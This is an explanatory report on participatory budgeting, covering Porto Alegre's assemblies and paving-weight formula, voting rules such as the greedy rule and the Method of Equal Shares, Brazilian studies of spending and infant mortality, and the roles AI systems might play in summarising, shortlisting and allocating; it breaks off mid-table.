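# Lessons from participatory budgeting for AI assistance in contested public spending

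## How participatory budgeting works and what AI could do in it

In participatory budgeting, residents propose projects and decide how a government spends part of its budget. It began in 1989 in Porto Alegre, a Brazilian city of about 1.3 million people, when the Workers' Party took over the city administration. Thousands of local governments have since adopted some version of it. The money is usually a small part of what a city spends, but it determines things like which streets get paved, and residents who wanted a different street paved have to live with the result.

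Researchers and some cities are testing AI systems on parts of participatory budgeting, such as summarising what thousands of residents have written or suggesting how to divide the money. Many of the difficulties these systems face arose in participatory budgeting well before the systems existed, and scholars have written about these difficulties since the 1990s.

### Porto Alegre's yearly cycle

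In Brazil the mayor's administration drafts the city budget and an elected chamber approves it. The Workers' Party added a long series of public meetings before the drafting. *Participatory budgeting in Porto Alegre* (de Sousa Santos, 1998) gives the fullest account of this process and describes its rules in the late 1990s.

The process started badly. Salaries took around 96% of spending in the 1989 budget, and the city finished none of the 42 kilometres of paving it had planned for the communities. Attendance fell, and one regional meeting the next year drew 25 officials and 16 residents. A tax reform and larger transfers from the federal and state governments then raised investment to 17% of the budget by 1992. The city began to build what residents had asked for at the meetings, and by 1993 about 10,000 people were coming to the official meetings.

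By then the city had 16 regions for participatory budgeting, and in 1994 it added five citywide themes, such as transport and health. In a typical year, residents met without officials in March and collected their demands. In March and April, officials had to account for the previous year's public works at a first round of assemblies, where residents also elected the first delegates. The number of delegates rose with turnout, but at a falling rate. Under the 1997 rules, a meeting of up to 100 people got one delegate for every 10 people, and a meeting of more than 1,000 got one for every 80.

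Through the spring, neighbourhood associations, mothers' clubs, housing cooperatives and other groups ranked their demands. From 1997 each region ranked five priorities out of twelve sectors, such as sewage, housing, paving and education, and then listed particular works within each sector, street by street. These meetings involved a lot of open discussion and voting. De Sousa Santos adds that the real negotiations tended to happen at informal meetings of community leaders.

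In June and July a second round of assemblies elected two councillors from each region and each theme. The municipal workers' union and the federation of neighbourhood associations each had one seat. *Case Study 2*, a World Bank note on the city (Wagle and Shah, 2003), gives the council's size as 44. Councillors served for one year, without pay, and could stand for re-election once. The delegates of their region or theme could recall them by a two-thirds vote. The council met weekly, and until the end of September it discussed revenue, spending and the criteria for dividing investment. From then until December it drew up the investment plan, which listed each project the city would carry out.

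The elected chamber received the budget on 30 September. The chamber could legally amend or reject it, and the participatory council had no legal standing. But voting against the draft meant opposing something that thousands of residents had helped to write, and the chamber mostly let it through. Many deputies resented this.

After that came the monitoring. The city printed the investment plan as a booklet, and Marquetti, Schonerwald da Silva and Campbell (2012), in *Participatory Economic Democracy in Action*, describe four ways in which residents used it or could use it. The council watched over the works, so did the delegates, officials had to report back at the next spring's assemblies, and anyone with a booklet could go and look. This mattered because the budget did not bind the mayor. As Gonçalves (2013), in *The Effects of Participatory Budgeting on Municipal Expenditures and Infant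 Mortality*, points out, public budgets in Brazil are indicative, and an administration may leave out works that the budget lists. In the late 1990s Porto Alegre had carried out or started about 95% of the works that residents had won, according to Marquetti and colleagues. During a financial crisis the figure dropped to 68% in 2003. (They also give 100% for the first two years, which is hard to square with the 42 kilometres that nobody paved.)

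### The weights

Once the city knew how much it would spend on, say, paving, it had to divide the money among the 16 regions. It did this with a points formula. Each region got a grade on three criteria: how much of the service it lacked, how many people lived there, and how high the region itself had ranked that sector. The council gave each criterion a weight. A region's points were

(need weight × need grade) + (population weight × population grade) + (priority weight × priority grade),

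and its share of the money was its points divided by the points of all regions together.

De Sousa Santos works through the 1997 paving budget, which covered 20 kilometres of streets. The weights that year were 3 for need, 2 for population and 3 for priority. Extremo Sul, on the edge of the city, had 20,647 inhabitants, and 80.21% of its streets needed paving. It got the top grade of 4 for need, the lowest grade of 1 for population, and 4 for priority because it had put paving first. Multiplying each grade by its weight gives 12 + 2 + 12 = 26 points. Centro, the wealthiest region, had 293,193 inhabitants and almost no unpaved streets (0.14%), and it ranked paving very low. It got 3 + 8 + 0 = 11 points. All regions together had 262 points, so Extremo Sul received 9.9% of the paving, or 1,985 metres, and Centro 4.2%, or 840 metres. A split by population alone would have given Centro about fourteen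 times as much as Extremo Sul.

For the 1998 budget, the council raised the weights for both need and priority to 4. A few years later, the Inter-American Development Bank's *Assessment of Participatory Budgeting in Brazil* listed a weight of 5 for priority. The table shows how these changes would affect the two regions if their 1997 grades stayed the same.

| Rules | Need | Population | Priority | Extremo Sul's points | Centro's points |
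|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 26 | 11 |
| 1998 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 34 | 12 |
| Early 2000s | 4 | 2 | 5 | 38 | 12 |

Each revision moved a little more money towards regions like Extremo Sul. Residents could see this because the city handed out the criteria in a booklet, and they could object because their own councillors voted on the criteria.

The city dropped some criteria after people objected. It removed an early criterion that gave points for "popular mobilization in the region" because groups could inflate their scores by packing meetings. It removed another, the region's importance for the organisation of the city, because it was vague and the mayor's technical staff awarded the grades. A 1991 rule that sent 70% of investment to five priority regions ended when the other eleven complained.

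The openness had limits, though. Before the formula divided the paving money, somebody had to decide how much paving would get compared with housing or sewage. The Inter-American Development Bank found that the administration calculated this split after the assemblies were over, and that the documents for participants explained it badly. Few people outside the departments involved understood it. Officials also ran most of the council's meetings, set the agenda and held most of the information. After complaints, a new rule made officials and councillors take turns chairing the meetings.

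### The usual form today

Porto Alegre's own process declined after the Workers' Party lost the city in 2004. Later administrations revised the rules several times (Participedia, an online collection of case studies, lists changes in 2005, 2007 and 2012), and the city's leaders eventually suspended the process, according to the World Resources Institute. Most Brazilian cities have abandoned the practice since 2020, according to *Participatory budgeting*, a briefing for the European Parliament (Kotanidis and Recchia, 2024). By then it had spread well beyond Brazil, usually in a lighter form.

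*Algorithmic Shortlisting in Participatory Budgeting* (Zambrano, Contet and colleagues, 2026) describes three stages in that form. Residents first submit ideas, often on a website, and experts estimate the costs. Officials or committees then shortlist the proposals by checking them, merging overlapping ones and cutting the list. Finally, the public votes, and the city funds winners until the money runs out, most often by going down the list in order of votes. New York's current round follows this pattern. *West Harlem residents propose street beautification, park upgrades as participatory budgeting ideas* (Chaudhary, 2026) reports that Upper Manhattan residents have submitted more than 100 ideas for spending $1 million and will vote on refined versions in the spring.

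Shortlisting is the stage outsiders know least about. Zambrano and colleagues call it obscure and poorly documented, and say that the committees typically have no well-specified objectives. Shortlisting also eliminates most proposals. In one round, Cambridge, Massachusetts, received over 1,300 proposals and put 20 on the ballot.

The lighter form requires much less of residents. A voter in Toulouse picks up to three projects and a voter in Warsaw up to ten, and neither has to attend weekly meetings or listen to anyone from another district. In return, a city can reach far more people. In Barcelona, 48,796 residents cast 211,812 votes over six days in May 2025 and chose 76 projects, according to Barcelona City Council's *Participatory Budgets to transform 76 citizen initiatives into real projects* (2025). But residents mostly no longer argue over criteria. Voters choosing from a list of projects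 don't decide how much weight to give need relative to population, as Porto Alegre's councillors did, although the officials who wrote the list may have. Some cities give people a larger role, and Kotanidis and Recchia describe versions where residents develop proposals with experts and then monitor the works.

Thousands of cities use participatory budgeting, but nobody has a good current count. The most complete survey, the *World Atlas of Participatory Budgeting* of 2019, found between 11,690 and 11,825 cases in 71 countries, many of them in Poland, where a national law requires 66 cities to take part. Some of those cases are regional governments or other institutions, so the number of cities is lower. The atlas's website, *Orçamentos participativos no mundo*, also shows two figures for the period after the pandemic, 10,081 and 4,032, without explaining the difference. News reports often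 cite "more than 7,000 cities", as Frederick (2026) does in *Participatory budgeting moves beyond the pilot stage in Albuquerque*, but *Toward sustainable governance with participatory budgeting* takes that number from a 2019 source, so it is old too.

Participatory budgets in the United States tend to run from half a million to two million dollars per district or small city. One Albuquerque district put $1.7 million to a vote open to residents as young as 11 (Frederick, 2026, *Albuquerque District 6 voters can weigh in on how to spend $1.7M*). Each member of Chicago's city council has $1.5 million a year for projects in their ward, and most give residents some say over it (CBS News, 2026, *Chicago alders get $1.5 million for their wards each year*). Cambridge has just halved its budget to $500,000 (Metcalf, 2026, *Cambridge halves participatory budgeting to $500,000 as 13th annual cycle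 kicks off*). Some European cities spend more. In the 2024 votes that Zambrano and colleagues studied, Toulouse had €8 million and 7,260 voters, or roughly €1,100 per voter, and Warsaw had €7.1 million and 75,255 voters, or roughly €94 per voter. Porto Alegre's 2002 plan came to about $35 million for 125 works and services.

### Four terms

*Deliberation* is discussion in which people give each other reasons before deciding, and may change their minds. A long or heated meeting doesn't necessarily involve deliberation. Marquetti and colleagues treat changing minds as the main difference between participatory democracy and merely counting votes. In participatory democracy, people revise some of their initial preferences once they understand other people's situations.

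*Capture* is control of the process or its results by officials, parties or organised groups at the expense of other residents. Porto Alegre's process was vulnerable to capture by both association leaders and officials. Association leaders generally picked the delegates, so a resident who belonged to no association had little chance of becoming a delegate. Officials steered the council's meetings.

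*Turnout bias* is the difference between what participants want and what the whole affected population wants, caused by who takes part. In 1996, 14,267 people came to Porto Alegre's two rounds of assemblies. The mayor's office estimated, generously, that smaller meetings brought the total close to 100,000, or 8% of the population. Low turnout leads to turnout bias only if the people who stay away want different things from the people who come.

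A decision has *legitimacy* if it ought to be accepted, and *perceived legitimacy* if people see it as fair and acceptable. A government can have one without the other. Kotanidis and Recchia note that about 85% of the cases in the 2019 atlas were in countries with immature democracies, and suggest that participatory budgeting there may serve more to legitimise the regime than to hand over power. In Porto Alegre, there was a sincere dispute about legitimacy itself. Deputies, who had won a legal election, asked why a councillor with fewer votes, in a body that no law recognised, should have more influence on the budget. Defenders of the council answered that the deputies' chamber had never seriously debated budgets and had used them to reward its supporters.

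### Disagreements of fact, interest and value

People arguing about a budget may disagree about different kinds of things, and the 20 kilometres of paving illustrates all of them.

If a resident of Centro doubts that 80.21% of the streets in Extremo Sul need paving, the disagreement is about a fact, and someone can check it by counting the streets.

Two neighbours in Extremo Sul may accept every figure and still have a conflict of interest, because each wants the first new road on their own street. They may agree on what would be fair, and they can often strike a bargain, with one street this year and the other the next. Much of the work at Porto Alegre's spring meetings involved settling conflicts of this kind.

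A *value disagreement* is about what matters more, and it would remain if everyone agreed on the facts. One person thinks paving money should go wherever the most streets are still dirt. Another thinks that rule gives too little to a region with fourteen times as many people. Counting streets won't resolve their disagreement, and even if they struck a bargain, they would still disagree about what matters more.

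Real arguments mix the three. Someone from Centro who wants population to count for more would also gain from it, and delegates from some regions did press for the population criterion. One way to separate the three is to imagine a person with no street in either region. She has nothing to gain, but to divide the money she would still have to decide how much need should count relative to population. Porto Alegre used weights of 3 and 2 for 1997. People still disagreed, but they could read the weights and vote to change them.

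### Five jobs for AI

Zambrano and colleagues mention AI projects at nearly every stage of the process. Together, these projects cover five jobs, each of which affects the power of different people.

The first job is summarising opinions. A large language model (LLM), an AI system trained on text that can read, summarise and write it, can go through more comments than any committee will. In Bowling Green, in the United States, LLMs produced a report on 3,940 ideas that about 8,000 residents had commented and voted on. The summary affects the residents who wrote comments, especially those with unusual views. If it leaves out their point, officials who read only the summary won't know that anyone made it.

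Zambrano and colleagues work on shortlisting. They train models on a city's past votes to predict how popular each new proposal will be, so that organisers can decide which ones to examine first. They argue that a documented algorithm would be more transparent than a closed committee, which is reasonable given how little is known about the committees. The change would affect proposers and the officials who now choose the shortlist. A model that learns from past votes is also likely to favour what past voters liked, which would disadvantage residents who didn't vote in those years or whose preferred proposals lost.

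An *AI mediator* drafts statements meant to win agreement from people who disagree. In Porto Alegre, community leaders did similar work in their informal meetings. The risk is to people with minority views, because a skilful draft can make it sound as if the group has dealt with their objections. Delegates could at least remove a councillor who bargained away their demands, but residents have no similar power over a model unless the city gives them one.

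A more radical use of AI is to have it vote for residents who don't, to offset turnout bias. An *AI representative* is a model given a description of a person and asked to vote as that person would. Using one gives absent residents votes they didn't cast and may not agree with, and makes the votes of those who turned up count for less.

The last job AI could do is propose an allocation, which affects every resident's power. Damle and Faltings asked LLMs to select winning projects using data about a community, such as its residents' age, education and location. Zambrano and colleagues think this experiment pushes AI to "a boundary of legitimacy that might be hard to accept", because a city could use such a tool to skip the vote.

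Drafts from above are not new. Porto Alegre's planning office helped write the budget every year, and the council then argued with it. But a system that outputs a single allocation has to trade need against headcount somehow, even if nobody has written the weights down. It *resolves* the disagreement by giving one recommendation. It could instead *defer* by reporting the disagreement and the options, and leaving the choice to people with the authority to make it. For the paving budget, it could simply show the council how many metres each region would get under several sets of weights.

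## Voting theory: how a rule turns divided votes into a budget

After residents vote, a city needs a rule for turning the ballots into a list of funded projects, and two reasonable rules can produce different lists from the same ballots. Researchers in social choice theory, a field between mathematics and economics, study such rules mainly by proving theorems. Unlike a case study, a theorem covers every possible set of votes, including ones that have never occurred in any city. But theorems take the votes as given, so they cannot establish whether voters understood the projects or whether the people who stayed at home wanted something else.

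Flanigan and Volić (2026), in *The New Mathematics of Democracy*, compare choosing projects for a participatory budget to the knapsack problem. In that problem, each item has a weight and a value, and the aim is to pack as much value as possible into a bag without exceeding a weight limit. Projects likewise have costs and must fit within a budget, but there are only ballots in place of known values. Somebody therefore has to decide what makes one affordable set of projects better than another.

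### The greedy rule

The usual method, which social choice theorists call the *greedy rule*, funds projects in order of votes, skipping any that no longer fit the budget, until the money runs out. Officials can explain it in a sentence, and anyone with the vote totals can check the result. It also comes close to maximizing voters' total satisfaction, if each voter's satisfaction is measured by the amount of money that goes to projects she voted for.

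Suppose ten voters share a budget of 100,000. Six approve projects A (30,000), B (30,000) and D (40,000). The other four approve only C (40,000). A, B and D have six votes each and together cost 100,000, so the greedy rule funds all three. The four supporters of C get nothing, although they are 40% of the voters.

A much narrower majority can do the same, and sometimes a group doesn't need a majority. Nelissen (2023), in *An Empirical Analysis of Participatory Budgeting in Amsterdam*, imagines a town whose four districts have 10,000, 9,900, 9,800 and 9,700 residents. If everyone votes for all the projects in their own district and no others, the largest district gets the whole budget with about a quarter of the votes.

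Many cities avoid this by dividing the money among districts before the vote. Peters, Pierczyński and Skowron (2020) point out in *Proportional Participatory Budgeting with Cardinal Utilities* that a project on the boundary of two districts then has to belong to one of them, and its supporters in the other can't vote for it. Cyclists or parents who live all over the city can't combine their votes either. They wanted a single citywide vote that would still give each group its fair share, whether or not its members were neighbours.

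### The Method of Equal Shares

Their answer, which they first named Rule X, is the *Method of Equal Shares*. It gives each voter an equal part of the budget, which can be spent only on projects that voter supports. The money exists only in the calculation. With a budget of B and n voters, everyone starts with

B / n.

A project is affordable if its supporters have enough money left between them to cover its cost. The supporters split the cost equally where they can, and anyone who can't manage an equal part pays whatever she has left. If every approved project counts as equally valuable, the price of a project is the smallest number ρ for which

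the sum, over all supporters, of min(money left, ρ) = the project's cost.

If a project costs 12,000 and its three supporters have 2,000, 10,000 and 10,000 left, ρ is 5,000. The first supporter pays her last 2,000 and the other two pay 5,000 each.

At every step, the method funds the affordable project with the lowest ρ and deducts the payments. It stops when no remaining project is affordable. (Where voters have said how much they value each project, a supporter pays ρ times her value for it, so ρ becomes a price per unit of value.)

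In the example, each of the ten voters starts with 10,000. The table shows the price of each project as the calculation proceeds.

| Project | Cost | Supporters | Price at the start | Price after A | Price after A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30,000 | 6 | 5,000 | funded | funded |
| B | 30,000 | 6 | 5,000 | 5,000 | funded |
| D | 40,000 | 6 | 6,667 | not affordable | not affordable |
| C | 40,000 | 4 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |

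A and B tie for the lowest price, and it makes no difference which comes first. The six pay 5,000 each for A and 5,000 each for B, leaving them nothing for D. The four together still have 40,000, exactly the cost of C. Equal Shares therefore funds A, B and C.

This result can look wrong because C wins with four votes over D, which costs the same and has six. A defender of the greedy rule will say that six people's wishes should outweigh four people's, for the last project as much as for the first. A defender of Equal Shares will answer that 60,000 has already been spent on what the six wanted, and that it's the others' turn. The two disagree about whether a vote should count for less once the voter has won something.

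### What the method guarantees

*The Complexity of Justified Representation with Additive Utilities* (2026) describes the aim as giving a "sufficiently cohesive" group of x% of voters power over at least x% of the budget. Peters and colleagues made this exact by borrowing a condition called *extended justified representation* from the theory of electing committees. If all the voters in a group approve every project in a set, and the group's share of the budget would pay for the whole set, then at least one member must have at least as many of her approved projects funded as there are projects in the set.

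In the example, the four voters' share is 40,000, which pays for C, so at least one of them must get a project. The greedy rule fails this test. The six voters' share is 60,000, which pays for A and B, so at least one of them must get two projects. Equal Shares passes both tests, and Peters and colleagues prove that it always does.

With simple approval ballots, the group's members could pay for their set of projects alone without any of them spending more than she started with. Equal Shares always takes the project with the lowest price first. The first member to run out of money has therefore paid prices at least as low as she would have paid for the group's set, so she must have got at least as many projects as that set contains.

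The guarantee is narrower than "proportional" suggests. It applies to at least one member of the group, because guaranteeing the same to every member is sometimes impossible. It protects only groups whose members agree on particular projects, so it would not have covered the four voters if each had wanted a different 40,000 project. Because n is the number of people who voted, Equal Shares divides power equally among participants and does not correct turnout bias.

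Stronger guarantees are harder to get. One could require that no group can take its share of the money and buy something that all its members like better. Peters and colleagues give an example with six voters and enough money for three of six projects, where every possible outcome breaks this condition. Researchers are still looking for the strongest guarantee that a fast calculation can deliver. One candidate is *full justified representation*, which also protects groups whose members agree less completely. *Strengthening Proportionality in Participatory Budgeting with Additive Utilities* (2026) examines whether a slightly weakened version would work when voters can say how much they value each project.

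Phragmén's rule, a nineteenth-century Swedish method, gives voters virtual money gradually instead of all at once, and has weaker formal guarantees than Equal Shares. It's unclear how much these differences matter in practice. *Proportionality Degree in Participatory Budgeting* (Filos-Ratsikas, Gogulapati and Kalantzis, 2026) measures how proportional the two rules are and finds them about equal, both in theory and on data from real votes.

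### What proportionality costs

In the example, the greedy rule spends 100,000 on projects that six of the ten people voted for, so spending on projects a voter approved averages 60,000 per voter. Equal Shares spends 60,000 on projects the six voted for and 40,000 on projects the other four voted for. This lowers the average by 13%, to 52,000, but every voter gets some of the projects they voted for.

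The loss can be far worse. *Utilitarian Guarantees for the Method of Equal Shares* (Baychkov, Brill and Peters, 2025) uses cases like this one. Nine of ten voters want a footbridge that costs the entire budget of 100,000, and the tenth wants a bench for 1,000. The nine voters' equal shares total only 90,000, which is less than the bridge's price. The tenth voter buys her bench, leaving 99,000 unspent and the nine with nothing. Any rule that satisfies the proportionality guarantee must fund the bench, whereas funding projects in order of votes would have built the bridge.

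Cities can prevent such cases by limiting the range of project costs. For a budget of $1 million and projects costing between $10,000 and $30,000, Baychkov and colleagues prove that Equal Shares always achieves at least 16% of the highest possible total satisfaction. This guarantee is low, but they show that no proportional rule can guarantee much more in general. It covers even the worst possible votes, and they expect real votes to produce much better results.

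Nelissen, then a master's student, used Equal Shares to recount 35 Amsterdam neighbourhood votes from 2019 to 2022. The city had counted them all with a version of the greedy rule. The median vote had 3,218 voters, and the median budget was €250,000. Equal Shares often leaves money unspent, so Nelissen tried two ways of spending the remainder. One applied the greedy rule to whatever was left. The other first reran Equal Shares with larger and larger imaginary budgets, until the winners would have cost more than the real budget.

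Depending on the version, 17% or 21% of the money went to different projects. The share of voters with at least one winning project rose from 94% to 96% or 97%, or about 70 more people in a typical vote. Average satisfaction, measured by the money spent on projects a voter approved, fell. Nelissen calls this loss slight and shows it in a chart, but gives no figure.

The averages don't show who gained and who lost. In the Noord Oost neighbourhood, Equal Shares replaced one €59,000 garden with eleven small projects, including a fashion show, a walking group and sports sessions for immigrant women. Voters who had got little under the greedy rule did better, but Nelissen concludes that most voters there should have preferred the garden. If residents had voted on which rule to use, thinking only of their own projects, the greedy rule might well have won.

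The gains were larger elsewhere. Flanigan and Volić report that when the Polish town of Wieliczka used Equal Shares in a real vote, 18% of voters got none of the projects they voted for, compared with 28% if the greedy rule had been applied to the same ballots. *Higher and more equal voter satisfaction*, written by supporters of the method, reports a similar pattern in a simulation for Warsaw. More voters got at least one of their projects, but slightly less money went to the projects that an average voter had chosen.

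Recounting old ballots under a different rule is an imperfect test, because residents might have voted differently under that rule. Equal Shares, for example, gives voters some reason to approve only their top priorities, so that their share of the budget isn't spent on projects they merely like. Maharjan, Majumdar and Pournaras (2024), in *Fair Voting Outcomes with Impact and Novelty Compromises*, add that people might also propose different projects. They recounted 345 participatory budgeting votes and found that Equal Shares tends to change the kinds of projects a city funds. The share of money going to public space fell by about 7 percentage points on average, and the shares for greenery and transport fell by nearly as much, while welfare, education and culture gained. A council that adopts Equal Shares because it is fairer to voters may therefore also shift spending between these areas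 without intending to.

### What a ballot leaves out

All of this depends on what counts as satisfaction, which the ballots usually don't settle. The worked example treated every approved project as equally valuable. In Toulouse in 2019, proposals included a €390,000 cycling project and €2,000 of birdhouses. Maly, Rey and colleagues (2023), in *Fairness in Participatory Budgeting via Equality of Resources*, doubt that both were worth the same to their supporters. Measuring satisfaction by a project's cost instead would rate a park on expensive land above the same park on cheap land, though it is no better.

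The choice can change which projects win. If satisfaction is proportional to cost, then A, B and D in the example are equally good value for their supporters, and a tie-break has to pick one. If it picks D, the six voters have 20,000 left, which is not enough for either A or B. Equal Shares then funds D and C and leaves 20,000 unspent.

Maly and colleagues suggest measuring the money spent on each voter's behalf rather than guessing how satisfied she is. They divide the cost of each winning project equally among its supporters. If A, B and C win, each of the ten voters has 10,000 spent on her behalf. If A, B and D win, six voters have 16,667 each spent on their behalf and the other four have nothing. This is easy to measure, but it counts voters as equally served when the same amount is spent on them, even if some benefit far more than others.

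A better ballot could supply some of the missing information. The simplest type is the approval ballot, on which people tick the projects they like, often up to a fixed number. It is quick to fill in but doesn't record how much voters care about each project. In one Paris district in 2019, a €560,000 sports facility renovation got 775 votes and a school's €3,000 board game project got 670. Officials can't tell from those totals whether voters thought the renovation was worth about 187 times as much money. Rankings record the order of a voter's preferences but not how much more they prefer one project to another. Points can record that, although one person's five points may not mean the same as another's.

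With *knapsack voting*, each voter picks a basket of projects whose total cost fits within the whole budget, so she has to give something up, as the city does. Flanigan and Volić count 32 elections that used it as the main ballot on one American platform, and report that voters often choose cheaper projects with it. A basket records only a voter's favourite combination, not her second choice or whether she'd still want the second playground if the city built the first. Cities also usually count the baskets with a greedy rule, which can still leave a minority with nothing.

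### Splitting a budget by percentages

Sometimes the question is how much of the budget each department should get. Partial funding is then possible, which ought to make compromise easier.

Suppose three voters want parks to get 80%, 20% and 20% of a budget, with the rest going to everything else. The mean is 40% and the median, the middle value, is 20%. If the first voter exaggerates and asks for 100%, the mean rises to about 47%, closer to the 80% she really wants, so she gains by lying. The median stays at 20% because it ignores how far her request is from the other two. This protects the result from exaggeration, but the drawback is that the median would be the same whether she honestly wanted 80% or 21%.

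Freeman, Pennock and colleagues (2019), in *Truthful Aggregation of Budget Proposals*, studied whether a rule could stop voters from gaining by exaggerating and still give minorities a proportional share. They call a rule proportional if, when each voter wants the whole budget to go to a single category, each category's share of the money equals its share of the voters. The median is not proportional. If 100 people want everything spent on schools and 99 want everything spent on parks, parks get nothing.

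With two categories, one solution is to add invented votes, called *phantoms*, and take the median of all the votes. There is one more phantom than there are real voters, and the phantoms are evenly spaced from 0% to 100%. For three voters, they are at 0, 33⅓, 66⅔ and 100. With the real votes of 20, 20 and 80, the median is 33⅓, so parks get a third of the budget. They still get a third if the first voter raises her 80 to 100. Freeman and colleagues prove that, among rules that treat all voters alike and whose results don't jump when a vote changes slightly, this is the only proportional one under which no voter can gain by lying.

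With three or more categories, the medians taken separately for each category may not add up to 100%. In one of the paper's examples, three voters want to divide a budget as follows.

| | Category 1 | Category 2 | Category 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First voter | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| Second voter | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Third voter | 90% | 0% | 10% |
| Median | 50% | 50% | 10% |

The medians add up to 110%. Freeman and colleagues fix this by letting the phantoms move. The phantoms all start at 0 and slide upwards together, raising the medians until they add up to exactly 100%. In their proportional version, the phantoms in this example stop at 0, 20, 40 and 60, and the budget splits 40, 40 and 20.

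They then prove that no voter can gain by lying under any rule of this kind. With the phantoms held fixed, a lie can only move the result away from what the voter wants. The phantoms then shift to bring the sum back to 100%, which may move the result back toward what she wants, but by no more in total than the lie moved it away.

The proof assumes that each voter has an ideal split and judges every other split by adding up how far it differs from that ideal in each category. The theorem therefore doesn't cover someone who thinks that underfunding the fire service is much worse than overfunding it. Rounding can also undermine the result. *Discrete Budget Aggregation* (2025) gives an example with four voters and whole units of money, in which one voter can gain by lying when the proportional version's answer is rounded.

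Even where the assumption holds, a truthful rule can't be both proportional and *Pareto optimal*. A split is Pareto optimal if no other split would bring one voter closer to their ideal without taking another further from theirs. Freeman and colleagues show that the only rule in their family that always achieves this is the one that minimises the total distance between the split and voters' ideals, which isn't proportional. Others have since found truthful rules outside the family, but *Truthful Budget Aggregation* (2024) reports that no rule of any kind can have all three properties.

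### When there is nothing to share

Equal Shares and the moving phantoms both deal with conflict by giving each side part of what it wants. That requires something divisible, or at least several projects to share out.

Suppose a street has room for either a bus lane or parking. Of ten voters with 100,000 between them, six want the bus lane, which costs 50,000, and four want the parking, which costs 30,000. Each group can afford its project from its own share, so the Method of Equal Shares in its basic form would fund both, but the city couldn't build both. If officials allow only one to win, one group gets nothing, whichever voting rule they use. Funding only 60% of the bus lane doesn't help either, since a lane that stops partway down the street may be of little use to buses.

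Maly and colleagues describe the simplest case of the same problem. Two voters want different projects and there is money for only one, so no allocation gives both a fair share. A bigger budget would solve their case but not the one on the street, where the shortage is of road space.

People who know the street may find a way round this. They could have a bus lane at rush hour and parking in the evening, or the parking supporters might accept something they want elsewhere. But a counting rule can only choose among the options on the ballot, so someone has to think of these compromises and put them there. Flanigan and Volić list incompatible projects among the features that researchers are still working into their models. A better model could keep the rule from funding both projects, but it would not settle any disagreement between the six and the four about whether streets should mainly serve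 buses or cars.

### Choosing a rule

The three voters' wishes for parks led to 20%, 33⅓% or 40% depending on the rule. The ten voters' ballots led to funding for D under one rule and C under another. No one learned a new fact or changed their mind in either case. The outcomes differed only because the rules gave different weight to a majority's wishes, a minority's claim to a share, and protection against exaggeration. Mathematics can show which combinations of these are impossible and how much of one a city gives up to get another, but not which matters most, so choosing a rule is a value judgement.

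Any AI system that proposes an allocation therefore applies a rule, whether the system or its designers chose it. Its list for the ten voters will either include C or leave four people with nothing. This is true whether programmers built in the greedy rule, an LLM wrote a new rule, or an LLM picked projects that seemed reasonable, though in the last case the rule is harder to find. Equal Shares is harder to explain than the greedy rule, as Nelissen concedes, but it records who paid for what. Yang and Scheurer (2025), in *Komitee Equal Shares*, turned that record into receipts for people dividing cultural grants in the Swiss city of Winterthur.

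As with the paving weights, a system could instead show the council the results under several rules, so the council would have to argue only about the money whose allocation depends on the rule. For the ten voters, A and B win under either rule, and only the last 40,000 would be allocated differently. In Amsterdam, about four-fifths of the money would have gone to the same projects under both rules.

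## City comparisons and village experiments: does participation change spending?

A mayor might have funded much the same projects without asking anyone, so to find out whether participation changes spending, researchers have to estimate what a government would have done without it. Some have compared Brazilian cities that adopted participatory budgeting with cities that didn't. These studies cover real city budgets, but the cities chose whether to take part. Other researchers have avoided that problem by running randomised trials, in which chance decides which places use which procedure. Those trials took place in villages and small rural settlements.

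### What changed in Brazilian cities

Gonçalves followed Brazilian municipalities from 1990 to 2004. Many of them split during those years, so she tracked 3,650 areas with the borders of 1970, of which 228 used participatory budgeting at some point. Comparing the two groups in a single year would be misleading because they were different to begin with. Instead she estimated how each area's spending changed when it adopted the process, relative to changes elsewhere in the same years:

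outcome = area effect + year effect + b × participatory budgeting + controls + error.

The area effect accounts for anything about a place that stays the same, such as its geography, and the year effect accounts for whatever happened to all of Brazil at once. The controls include the mayor's party, the total budget and separate trends for each state. The estimate of interest, b, is the change associated with participatory budgeting after accounting for these other factors.

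By this estimate, participatory budgeting raised the share of spending on health and sanitation by 3.3 percentage points, from a national average of about 11% in 1990. The shares for housing and urban services, education and culture, and administration each fell by 1 to 1.5 points. Total spending per resident didn't change, so the cities were moving money between categories. Infant deaths fell by about 2 for every 1,000 children under one.

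Gonçalves concludes that spending moved towards what residents wanted, since sanitation regularly ranked near the top in their assemblies, but spending matched their priorities less closely than this suggests. Most municipalities never published their residents' rankings, so she relies mainly on Porto Alegre's. Residents there ranked housing first in five of the thirteen years from 1992 to 2004, yet the spending category that includes housing lost share in the adopting areas. They ranked paving in the top three in twelve of those years. Brazilian cities usually lay sewers and pave the street together, and record the paving under health and sanitation, so some of the 3.3 points may have gone to paving.

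It's also unclear how much of the fall in infant deaths came from the extra spending. Gonçalves separately estimated how infant deaths vary with the share of the budget spent on health and sanitation. Her figures imply that an extra 3.3 percentage points would prevent about 0.2 deaths per 1,000, or about 0.5 if the money were as effective as it seemed to be in areas with participatory budgeting. Both numbers are far below 2. This isn't conclusive, because one year's spending is a crude measure of sewers that last for decades. But it suggests that most of the improvement came from something else, either better use of existing money or other changes in the cities that adopted the process. Gonçalves favours the explanation that money was better used because residents were watching the works.

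In *Brazil let its citizens make decisions about city budgets. Here's what happened*, Wampler and Touchton (2014) found larger effects on health. They studied Brazil's 250 largest cities, more than 120 of which adopted participatory budgeting between 1990 and 2008. After accounting for other political and economic factors, they found that infant mortality was almost 20% lower in cities that had used it for more than eight years. The effects were stronger when the mayor came from the Workers' Party. They interpret the growth in the effects over time as a sign that officials and residents were gradually building better institutions.

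Touchton and Wampler also report that adopting cities spent more on education, whereas Gonçalves found that education's share of the budget fell. Both results could be right, since spending can rise while its share falls, but they don't help a city much in predicting what will happen to its schools. In a later study, Touchton and Wampler again found lower infant mortality, especially where the process was well established. They found no significant link with access to hospitals or with how long people lived.

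### The cities that chose to take part

In Brazil the mayor alone decides whether to adopt participatory budgeting. A mayor who wants to build sewers in poor districts may also want to hold assemblies there, and would then build the sewers even without the assemblies. The adopting areas were also richer and better educated at the start, and the share of households connected to a public sewer was about 20 percentage points higher there than in the other areas.

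Gonçalves responded with stricter comparisons. She allowed richer and poorer areas to follow different trends, then compared each adopter only with a non-adopter that had similar income or schooling in 1991. Finally, she dropped the non-adopters and compared the 228 adopters with one another, using only differences in when they started and stopped. This removes the effect of any lasting trait that adopters share, measured or not.

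| Comparison | Change in health and sanitation share | Change in infant deaths per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
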